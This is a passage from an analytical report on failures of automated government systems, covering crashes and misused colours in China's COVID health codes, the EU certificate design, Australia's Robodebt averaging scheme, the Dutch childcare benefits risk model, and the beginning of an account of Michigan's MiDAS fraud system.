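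| Place and date | What set off the failure | How long it lasted | What people could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, 20 December 2021 | New 48-hour test rule | Until the end of the day, or about 24 hours | Have identity cards photographed at subway stations |
| Xi'an, 4 January 2022 | Another round of mass testing | About two hours | Little, since other apps lacked test results |
| Beijing, 26 January 2022 | Technical failure during mass testing | About an hour, longer on Alipay | Some people missed their tests |
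| Shanghai, 9 April 2022 | First day of a new test code | Partly unresolved the next day | Register with identity documents or paper codes |
| Chengdu, 2 September 2022 | First day of a new testing system | Into the night | Use an older test under relaxed rules |

Beijing's failure was the mildest. Global Times' *Beijing health code briefly crashes as city launches mass testing* (2022) does not give a cause, so the crash may not have been due to an overload. The health code recovered on WeChat and the city's own platform before it did on Alipay, so some residents had another way to access it.

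Shanghai's data centre admitted that it had built the new code in a rush and had not tested it at scale, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Big Data Center apologizes for inconvenience caused by network jam* (2022). Shanghai has some of China's best engineers, yet it made the same basic mistake that Xi'an had made three months earlier. Shanghai did have a fallback, though, and staff registered 2.04 million people for tests by the end of the first day, a quarter of them without the new code.

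In Chengdu, social media users complained on the night of 1 September that the system for registering tests had collapsed, according to What's on Weibo. The city introduced a new system the next day, and it crashed that evening. Residents queued in the rain until officials sent them home, Huang (2022) reported in *Issues resolved after crash of testing system*. The city blamed an unexpected rush of tests, according to Zhang in *Locked-down Chinese city apologises after mandatory Covid testing system crashes*. But the authorities had ordered daily testing in a city of 21 million people, so they should have expected a rush.

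Chengdu responded to the crash better than it had prepared for it. The next day, the city let people leave their compounds with a test from the past 48 hours instead of 24 and promised to stagger test times. Schools agreed to enrol students who had missed a test because of the crash. Relaxing the rule helped people immediately, whether or not engineers had repaired the software.

These cases suggest that officials learned to limit the harm from a crash sooner than they learned to prevent one. A famous failure, a public punishment and strong central authority were not enough to stop large cities from repeating the failure, although we can't tell from these cases how many cities prepared successfully. Officials in Shanghai and Chengdu could have tried their new systems in one district first, but they were trying to contain outbreaks and probably felt they had no time.

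A single national code might have handled these rushes better. Outbreaks hit one or a few cities at a time, and a platform built for 1.4 billion people would have had spare capacity for Xi'an's 13 million. But a faulty update to that platform could have closed checkpoints nationwide.

### Wrong colours

A wrong colour was much harder to notice than a crash. Liu and two research assistants interviewed 38 users in 15 provinces between April and June 2020. The users' average age was 29, and all but one had held only green codes. The interviews therefore can't provide an error rate, but they are better evidence of what happened after an error. They probably understate the difficulties of older people.

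In mid-March a student in Tianjin found that his code had turned red for no apparent reason. The guard at his housing compound refused to let him in, so he climbed the wall to get home. When he called the helpline, the representative could only file an appeal, not tell him what was wrong. His code turned green again at two in the morning, less than a day later. He got no explanation, and neither he nor the helpline learned anything that could prevent another error.

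Mistaken green codes were even less visible, because an infected person with a green code had no reason to complain and the people they met were unlikely to trace an infection back to the code. One interviewee began to doubt strangers' green codes after the system misjudged her father.

Fear of errors also led people to give the system false information. A law student with a chronic sore throat told the app she had no symptoms, because she doubted that the algorithm could tell her condition from COVID-19. Others showed guards old screenshots of green codes. An official who saw mostly green codes could therefore have overestimated how healthy people were.

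Guards and local officials often ignored the code's colour and were more lenient with people they knew and stricter with strangers. One guard let neighbours through unchecked, and an employee in Shanghai noticed that speaking the local dialect was enough to get past another. A retired teacher drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities, but neighbours noticed his Harbin number plate and officials told him to quarantine for two weeks. He had to get the city's disease control centre to confirm his status.

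People without a working phone had even fewer options. One man, whose phone had broken and who had run out of money, walked more than 20 kilometres from his quarantine hotel to the centre of Guangzhou because he couldn't show a code on public transport. Some communities gave older residents paper certificates, but not all checkpoints accepted them. One woman could use hers to leave her compound but not to take the subway.

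Some rules treated ordinary behaviour as a warning sign. In January 2022 a student in Beijing lost her green code days after buying over-the-counter medicine, and Teng reported that the same was happening to others across the city. Users saw a pop-up message that the app could no longer determine their risk. The rule may have helped find people who were treating symptoms at home, but it also gave people with headaches a reason to avoid pharmacies.

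Public complaints sometimes changed the codes. Yang and Su (2020), in *Public Voice via Social Media*, studied online comments and concluded that they had influenced both policy and product design. In May 2020, Hangzhou officials proposed turning the three colours into a permanent health score based on medical records and lifestyle. They backed down after heavy criticism, according to Cong. People could organise more easily against an announced plan than against scattered errors that each user experienced alone.

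### Red codes for bank depositors

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the codes against people who posed no known health risk. Customers of several rural banks in the province could not withdraw their savings, and some travelled to the city. Zhong explains that their codes turned red, apparently to keep potential protesters off the streets.

Zhengzhou's disciplinary commission counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Shen and Wang report that 446 received them on entering the city. The other 871 had stayed outside the city and scanned a Zhengzhou venue's code that someone had sent them. *When Grid Meets Web* reports that the authorities removed one official and disciplined four others.

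The depositors had an advantage over the student in Tianjin because they belonged to an identifiable group and could compare their experiences. Hundreds of people who had never entered Zhengzhou could hardly have caught the virus there, and because they all had money in the same banks, coincidence was very hard to believe. If officials had instead turned the codes of 1,317 unrelated critics red over several months, each critic might have blamed a glitch.

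The punishments did not remove local officials' power to change people's code colours. In August, Minquan, a county of 700,000 people elsewhere in Henan, gave all its residents red or yellow codes to control an outbreak. The authorities reversed the policy after an online backlash, according to Sixth Tone's *Mass Red, Yellow Health Codes Confuse Henan County Residents* (2022). Minquan's officials were trying to control disease rather than silence protesters, but they also replaced individual assessments with a local decision. Shen and Wang recommend transparent national rules for changing a colour, a right to appeal, and penalties for abuse.

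An AI system would not prevent this kind of misuse. Officials who can override its output can present their own decision as the model's, and the people affected may not be able to tell. A log of every manual change, held by a body outside the local government, would make the deception easier to detect.

### The EU certificate

In the European Union, each member state issued its own COVID certificates for vaccination, a negative test or recovery, but all had to use the same format under Regulation (EU) 2021/953, which took effect in July 2021. The issuer signed each certificate with a secret cryptographic key, and countries exchanged the matching public keys through a shared gateway. An inspector in Portugal could then check a Polish certificate with keys already stored on a phone, without contacting a server in Poland.

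Travellers could carry the certificate as a file or on paper. If Poland's issuing system crashed, people couldn't get new certificates, but existing ones still worked. Xi'an's residents, however, needed a live connection when they reached the gate.

A common format did not remove every common cause of failure. Anyone who stole a country's secret key could have produced forgeries that passed inspection across Europe. Other countries would then have had to stop trusting the key, which would also have invalidated the genuine certificates signed with it.

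The certificate also did less than a health code, because it recorded a past medical event and could not show that its holder had met an infected person the day before. But it contained no changing risk rating, so local officials could not turn it red. Member states could use compatible certificates without sharing a policy, and each still set its own rules on where people needed one.

The EU had well over a year longer than Hangzhou to design its system. China's standards agency published its formats less than three months after the first health code, but cities had already built their systems and were not required to change them. The comparison suggests that the format should be binding before agencies build their systems, even if each agency then runs its own system.

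### Evidence that the codes reduced infection

Because cities launched their codes at different times, Xiao could estimate the codes' effect by comparing cities that had introduced one with those that had not yet. The study used launch dates for 322 cities. About two weeks after a launch, growth in infections was around 70% lower than in the comparison cities. After four weeks, emissions of nitrogen dioxide, a rough measure of economic activity, were 24% higher. Cities seemed to reopen without a new wave of infections.

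Cities may have changed other policies at the same time, so Xiao used phone location data to account for people's movement and official emergency levels to account for other restrictions. Launches did not systematically coincide with changes in those levels, and the cities showed no differences in trend before the launches.

Cities where mobile payments and online finance were more common in 2018 tended to launch health codes earlier. Xiao also used this pattern to test whether the codes reduced infections, since habits in 2018 can't have been a response to the outbreak. The earlier launches predicted by those habits were still associated with fewer infections. However, these cities may also have had better hospitals or more home deliveries, which could have reduced infections without a code.

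Xiao's comparison accounts fairly well for lockdowns, but it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the checkpoints, because it dates each launch from the announcement that officials would check codes in certain public places. A paper pass and a thermometer at the same checkpoints might have achieved part of the reduction. Cong argues that the codes were so entangled with guards, temperature checks and home visits that their effect is difficult to isolate. Cities with and without codes could also be compared only briefly, because every city in the sample had a code by the end of March.

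Xiao put the results into a model of the epidemic to estimate the national effect. In the model, the codes saved about 200,000 lives and 0.5% of GDP in 2020, although they identified only 53% of infections. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the virus would have spread without the codes, so they are much less certain than the comparison between cities.

By the model's rough estimate, if only 20% of people had adopted the codes instead of about 90%, deaths would have been 64,000 higher and the economic benefit about two-thirds smaller. On these numbers, the codes would still have saved most of the 200,000 lives at 20% adoption.

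Xiao's evidence comes from early 2020, when tests were scarce and a way to estimate risk without them was especially valuable. By the time Xi'an's code crashed, the city was testing millions of people within days, and residents needed the app mainly to show their results. The app may have been much less useful in that role, yet a crash could disrupt testing across the whole city.

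## National welfare algorithms in Australia and the Netherlands

Everyone in the queue knew when a Chinese health code crashed, but a wrong colour could look like an ordinary decision. National welfare systems in Australia and the Netherlands made wrong decisions that looked ordinary for years. Australia's Robodebt applied a fixed rule and used no AI. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to help choose which families to investigate. Officials in both countries received warnings long before the government repaired the damage.

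### How averaging created false debts

In Australia, a person's income support for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but employers report a yearly total to the tax office. Robodebt compared the two by spreading the yearly total evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. (All amounts in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.) The year's earnings are $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The person owes nothing but receives a demand for $5,850. A 10% "recovery fee", which the system added automatically if the person did not reply, would bring the demand to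 $6,435.

Averaging gave the right answer for someone with steady earnings, and sometimes it understated what a person owed. The system spread earnings over the employment dates that the employer had given the tax office, so accurate dates would have prevented the false debt in this example. But the dates were sometimes wrong. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a woman who left a job in November 2010 but whose tax record showed her working there all year. The system raised a debt of $5,874.53, which the department later reduced to zero.

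Accurate dates would not have helped people whose hours varied. A casual security guard confirmed his yearly income online because the figure was correct. The system then averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43. This debt also fell to zero once he gave more detail about his earnings.

In six of the complaints Glenn investigated, the debts initially totalled about $20,600. Staff reassessed them and cut the total by 92%, to about $1,700. People with large errors were more likely to complain, so this can't be the average error for the whole scheme.

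### From 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 notices a week

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data since 2004. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated about 20,000 that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. Compliance officers asked recipients for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from their employers. The officers' guidelines allowed averaging only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income.

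The new scheme made averaging the default and left people to disprove the result. The department stopped asking employers for records, although some of the earnings were more than five years old and the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Until January 2017, the department's first letters omitted the compliance helpline's number. Many people who rang Centrelink's general lines waited a long time, and staff sent some of them back to the website that had confused them.

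Checking every discrepancy also meant checking many people who were less likely to owe anything. Suppose 80% of the 20,000 most suspicious discrepancies reflect real overpayments, but only 30% of the other 280,000 do. Checking the first group means questioning 4,000 people who owe nothing, while checking everyone means questioning 200,000 such people. Questioning them does little harm if an officer examines each case, but it can leave many with debts they don't owe if the system raises a debt whenever someone fails to reply.

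The department introduced the scheme in stages:

- A pilot in 2015 covered about 2,600 people.
- From July 2015, staff reviewed 100,000 cases and did the averaging by hand.
- In July 2016, the automated system began with about 1,000 cases.
- In September 2016, the department started the full automated rollout.

In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The department had previously investigated that many cases in a year. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the previous annual number.

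The department did not wait for the pilot's results, although the sequence looks like a staged rollout. It began the 100,000 manual reviews eight weeks before the date of its final report on the pilot. It then listed a low rate of appeals among the pilot's results, although reviewers had changed the debt in seven of the first eight appeals they decided.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later called the pilot's results alarming, in passages reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging.

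The manual stage was also a poor test of the automated one because everyone who responded during it spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The automated system removed that conversation, and Glenn thought the department had failed to recognise how much it mattered.

### Early warnings and a late halt

Lawyers warned about income averaging before the new scheme had used it to raise any debts. The table uses evidence from the Ombudsman, the Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Department of Social Services, in the first row, was responsible for welfare policy, while the Department of Human Services ran the scheme.

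| Date | Who or what gave the warning | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services | Averaging might not comply with the law, and the debts could be wrong | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| 2015 | The pilot | Most reviews would probably lead to inaccurate debts | The department expanded the scheme |
| January 2017 | A Centrelink employee | The system counted some income twice, and staff could not check its results against earlier evidence | A media statement called the claims incorrect |
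| April 2017 | Ombudsman | Letters were unclear, and the department did not know how many debts were too high | The department improved the system but kept averaging |
| 2018 | Ombudsman | Averaging might be unlawful | Officials replied that it used the best available evidence |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Parts of the averaging process broke social security law | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

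The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, also rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases. Each ruling helped one person, and the tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

Correcting individual debts may have made the general fault harder to see. The department told the Ombudsman that complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters it had sent, but Glenn suggested that staff were resolving many problems through reassessment without recording them as complaints. One woman wrote to the minister that she had lost a job and had suicidal thoughts because of the stress, and the department apparently did not treat her email as a complaint.

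Even so, the Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer given to the Parliament of Australia. By January, newspapers were reporting many similar stories. The fully automated system had been running for only about four months, so its national scale probably did help expose the fault quickly.

The department could also act quickly. It paused the system in January 2017, then rewrote the letters, added the helpline number and tested new screens with users. But it kept the averaging, so it made a faulty calculation easier to use. The scheme had several names, including Online Compliance Intervention and Check and Update Past Income.

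The Ombudsman's inquiry was the best opportunity to stop the scheme. Glenn criticised the rushed rollout and recommended that any expansion be gradual. He also found that the department had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low. However, he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. The system resumed after his report.

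Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the law. The Royal Commission found that Social Services had tried to conceal critical information from his office. Officials also falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted its plans in response to the legal concerns of 2014. As late as April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the recommendations. These dealt with matters such as clearer letters and better support, so the department could carry out all of them and still raise unlawful debts.

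The problem was therefore detected early, but correcting it took nearly three years from the public outcry and five from the first legal advice. In the formula for errors before correction, correction time accounted for most of the harm. By the end of 2016, the pilot, the manual reviews and the automated system together could have produced debts for about 230,000 people at most. The final total was about 433,000, so stopping in January 2017 would have spared at least 200,000 people.

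### How many people and how much money

Published totals differ, mostly because they count different things. The most recent authoritative figures come from Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment of June 2026:

- The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.
- It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

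On these figures, about 52,000 people received a false or unproven debt but paid none of it, and the government never collected about $1 billion of what it had demanded. The Royal Commission gave slightly lower amounts, with $746 million refunded to 381,000 people and $1.751 billion in debts written off. The two sums overlap, because much of the refunded money had been paid towards debts that the government later cancelled.

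A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated the debts at $1.73 billion in 2022 and agreed with the court's count of 433,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of "more than 500,000 victims", which may include people who had to answer a letter but never received an averaged debt. The court's figure is a better count of people with unlawful debts.

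The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and one person could have several. In 2016 the automated system sent debt notices to 126,571 people. Many others received only a first letter, and about 20% of the people contacted had no debt. Critics called this 20% the system's error rate. Glenn rejected the term because asking someone to explain a discrepancy isn't an error. The figure also left out the more serious mistakes, which affected people the system did charge.

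### The settlement and the findings of corruption

The government announced in 2020 that it would cancel the debts and repay what it had collected. It settled a class action that November, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of about $112 million. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent.

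In June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement and approved a new one that adds $475 million in compensation to the earlier payments. Beach put the total at up to $548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. About 116,000 people had registered. Most can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay more but requires evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028, so some people will have waited more than a decade.

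The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The judge wrote that there were many documented cases of such deaths.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses must answer the commission's questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them.

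The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had nevertheless found that he failed in his responsibility as a minister. He knew that the plan involved averaging and that lawyers had said it needed new legislation, but he did not ask why the proposal stated a few weeks later that no legislation was necessary.

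### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance from the tax authority and pay part of the childcare bill themselves. In the 2010s the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters or demanded far more money than they could have owed. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe) traces the scandal partly to a political focus on efficiency and fraud early in that decade.

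The repayment rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Suppose a family received €10,000 in a year and had to contribute €1,000 of its own. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €800, the Dutch tax authority decided they had no right to any benefit for that year and demanded the full €10,000 back. A proportionate rule would have reduced their benefit only slightly. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years.

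From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. The model compared each application with past cases and gave it a score, and caseworkers reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

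A model of this kind can reflect whom its users suspected rather than who made errors. If 5% of families in each of two groups of 1,000 make an error, and caseworkers check 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. A model trained on the number of errors found would rate the first group as four times as risky, and caseworkers would then check it even more.

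In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe found a similar loop in the tax authority's monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them for a caseworker to examine. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

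### The model, the law and the officials

The risk model caused only part of the harm. It influenced which families caseworkers investigated, making those without Dutch nationality more likely to be chosen. It did not determine how much families had to repay. If the authority had chosen the same number of families at random, the burden would have fallen less heavily on particular groups, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined people over small errors.

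Officials also pursued families whom no model had selected. In 2014, after a fraud team suspected a childminding agency, the authority stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used it, without first establishing that each parent had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman condemned this treatment in 2017.

Some of the damage happened when one office misread another's data. Officials ticked a box labelled "1x1" when someone's case needed further assessment. Enbergs and colleagues report that caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and took the box to mean proven fraud, so they refused these people a personal payment plan. Several divisions could also add or change warnings in the central database using different standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had entered a warning or acted on it.

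Neither mistake required a learning algorithm. But the shared database made a doubtful entry about a family visible to several offices, each of which could take it as confirmation, so the entry did more damage than an error in a single local file would have.

The highest administrative court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019 and allowed the authority to demand proportionate repayment. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all contributed to an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned the next month. A broader parliamentary inquiry reached similarly harsh conclusions in 2024.

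The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had accepted roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the standard payment, such as a lost home or business. The compensation also covers harm from the strict repayment rule and the officials' conduct, so the number of applicants doesn't measure how many people the risk model harmed.

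### Did automation and speed matter?

A defender of automation could reasonably argue that these were failures of law and honesty, not of automation. Robodebt's formula was unlawful whether a computer or a person applied it, and officers did apply it by hand from July 2015. Officials hid legal advice from the people who could have stopped the scheme. In the Netherlands, judges endorsed the rule that did the most financial damage.

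The objection is right about how the wrongs began, but it does not explain their scale. Under the old Australian process, the expense of human checks limited how many people a bad rule could affect. Staff could investigate about 20,000 cases a year. If they had continued at that pace until November 2019 and got every case wrong, they would have harmed fewer than 90,000 people, about a fifth of the actual number. The expected savings of $1.7 billion over five years depended largely on investigating far more cases than staff could.

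Automation also made mistakes easier to miss. A compliance officer who rang an employer would soon learn that someone had worked for only half the year. The automated system had no such step, so it treated a failure to reply as an admission, even if the letter had gone to an old address. In this respect, removing people did more harm than the software's arithmetic, which was simple and correct.

The Dutch case supports the objection more strongly. Caseworkers stayed in the process, and much of the harm came from their decisions. Adding a human to an automated system therefore doesn't guarantee much protection, particularly when the human believes a flag means guilt and the law forbids a proportionate response.

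The effects of speed are harder to separate from those of dishonesty. Morrison authorised work on the proposal on 20 February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it 33 days later. A slower process would have given lawyers and other departments more time to notice that the proposal no longer mentioned averaging, but the officials who concealed it might have kept concealing it. The Royal Commission's preface, quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, condemns the "dishonesty and collusion" and "how rushed its implementation was".

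A slower rollout would have limited the harm, even with the same law and the same officials. If the department had kept the automated system at 1,000 cases a month until an independent body had checked the debts against payslips, only a few thousand people would have received notices before the public criticism began. Honest officials would have been a better safeguard, but a government can't know in advance that it has them.

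Pressure to meet targets encourages people to rush. It also gives them a reason to ignore problems or, if they are dishonest, to lie about them. The Royal Commission found that senior managers measured success by completed reviews and savings, and that their briefings to the minister during 2016 did not include staff concerns. It also concluded, in a passage reprinted by Self Employed Australia, that no decision-maker asked whether the scheme should go ahead at all.

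### What national uniformity added

The same rule applied across Australia, so one decision could end it for everyone. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. That month, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court declared a debt against one claimant, Deanna Amato, invalid. The reasoning applied equally to hundreds of thousands of other debts. By contrast, lawsuits over Michigan's unemployment system could help only people who had claimed in Michigan.

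The errors were also easier to correct because the same calculation had produced all the debts. The department could search its records for averaged debts, cancel them and refund the payments without asking each person to prove a mistake. A single class action could represent people in every state, including those with only a few hundred dollars at stake, who would rarely have found it worthwhile to sue alone.

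But the first general ruling against a national scheme costs the government more, so officials have more reason to avoid one. An agency can keep giving up individual debts if that protects a billion dollars of others. Before Amato's case, another claimant, Madeleine Masterton, challenged averaging in the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the need for a judgment on the method.

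A single national court can also prolong a bad rule. While the highest Dutch administrative court supported the all-or-nothing rule, parents had little hope of winning anywhere in the country. If regions had run their own schemes under their own courts, one might have adopted a proportionate rule earlier and put pressure on the others to follow. When the Dutch court reversed its position, the change applied nationwide.

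That ruling didn't repair the earlier damage as neatly as in Australia. The Dutch harm came from risk scores, suspicions, misread entries and harsh repayment decisions, so the authorities had to examine each family's history. Central control helps a government undo a national fault quickly if it can list everyone affected and recalculate what they were owed, but it helps far less if the government has to reconstruct thousands of separate decisions. A learned model would probably create the same difficulty if nobody recorded its role.

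### Reforms in both countries

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the points where the warnings failed. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, that senior officials be told about important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Under another recommendation, frontline staff would have a way to report problems and get a response.

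The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia. That count excludes a proposal to reduce the secrecy of Cabinet documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. The Commission thought these changes should be enough to prevent the same type of corrupt conduct.

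The recommendations on automation are weaker. The Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. Where agencies automate decisions, it wanted them to explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing Robodebt's formula would have exposed its flaw, but auditors of a language model would also need to test its decisions on real cases.

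The Dutch government created a public register of algorithms and appointed an algorithm watchdog within the Data Protection Authority. The watchdog looks for risks that span agencies, which suits a welfare system whose offices exchange data automatically. But Segeren and colleagues found in 2025 that it had no formal powers of its own in this coordinating role. It could identify a dangerous system but could not stop one itself, so it had to rely on persuasion and the powers of other regulators.

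Dutch agencies also face conflicting demands. They have to treat people as individuals while standardising their work, and serve claimants while policing them. After the scandal, politicians put more weight on care and service. Segeren and colleagues observe that efficiency has since returned to the agenda, with AI proposed as the answer to staff shortages.

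## Fragmented adoption in American states

Australia and the Netherlands each ran a single national scheme. In the United States, the federal government pays for much of the welfare system and sets basic rules, but the states run most of the programmes. Each state buys its own computer systems, decides when to replace them and negotiates its own contracts.

States administer unemployment insurance with federal grants, which they receive on condition that they use methods likely to pay people in full and on time and offer a fair hearing to anyone they refuse. Under Medicaid, states write their own plans and the federal government approves them. States have particular freedom over home care for elderly and disabled people. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) explains that applicants must need the level of care a nursing home provides, but each state defines that level. Someone who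 needs limited help with three basic activities, such as bathing, dressing and eating, would qualify in New Jersey, but in Washington, DC, those needs alone would score three of the nine points required.

### How MiDAS inferred fraud

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment claims. The system cost $47 million and replaced one that was about thirty years old. The state's unemployment agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026).

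MiDAS was conventional software rather than AI. It followed "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of rules, and the agency wrote them. A 2020 order in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how a case could go from suspicion to punishment without anyone looking at it:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits a person had claimed, and flagged any discrepancy.
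2. It sent the person a questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no reply arrived in time, it recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also said that any mistake was unintentional.
4. It sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded the overpayment, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
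5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then took the person's tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent to mislead, which MiDAS had no way to determine. It inferred intent largely from people's failure to reply to its questions, which is weak evidence when most of the people questioned are honest. Suppose a system questions 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud. If 80% of the fraudsters and half of the honest people fail to reply, the system will accuse 530 people, of whom 450 (85%) will be innocent.

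Many people had good reasons not to reply. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so it often sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account the following May, and a year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay $28,380 in penalties. The court record shows that Cahoo got an email alert, although Gilman writes that the agency sent no emails or letters telling people to check their accounts. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, chose to receive letters, and the agency sent them to an address she had left.

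The agency also averaged earnings, as Robodebt did, but over a quarter instead of a year. Honest claims for weeks without work could therefore look like fraud.

The state had hired a consulting firm, CSG, to advise on fraud detection. CSG recommended averaging only when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. But CSG advised that an examiner review the system's recommendations and that the questionnaire set out the evidence and the possible penalty. The agency's new form left out the facts behind the accusation and no longer warned people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

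### How many accusations were wrong

Michigan eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
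| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

A higher, better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases. The agency and the US Department of Labor found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final figures are better evidence because they cover far more cases.

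Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Because the fraud penalty was four times the overpayment, someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake could be charged $5,000 when they should have had to return only $1,000.

Investigators roughly halved the reversal rate, but almost half of their findings were still wrong. One reason is that staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer, so they repeated its reasoning instead of checking it. They also relied on the same averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in a large batch of these cases to averaging. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the comparison can't isolate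 the effect of human review.

It can be hard to tell whether a person took part in a decision. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the system's log labeled decisions "batch", which meant an automatic step. Those decisions took a few seconds and were made between 8 pm and 1 am.

The findings covered 49,910 people. Gilman reports that the penalties Michigan collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. Estimates of the resulting bankruptcies in the sources Gilman cites range from more than 1,000 to more than 11,000.

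### Detection and correction in Michigan

Legal aid offices received a flood of calls soon after the launch. By 2014 enough cases had reached administrative judges to alert the agency. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Agency managers responded by complaining about the judges. The agency's helpline provided little warning because more than 90% of calls went unanswered.

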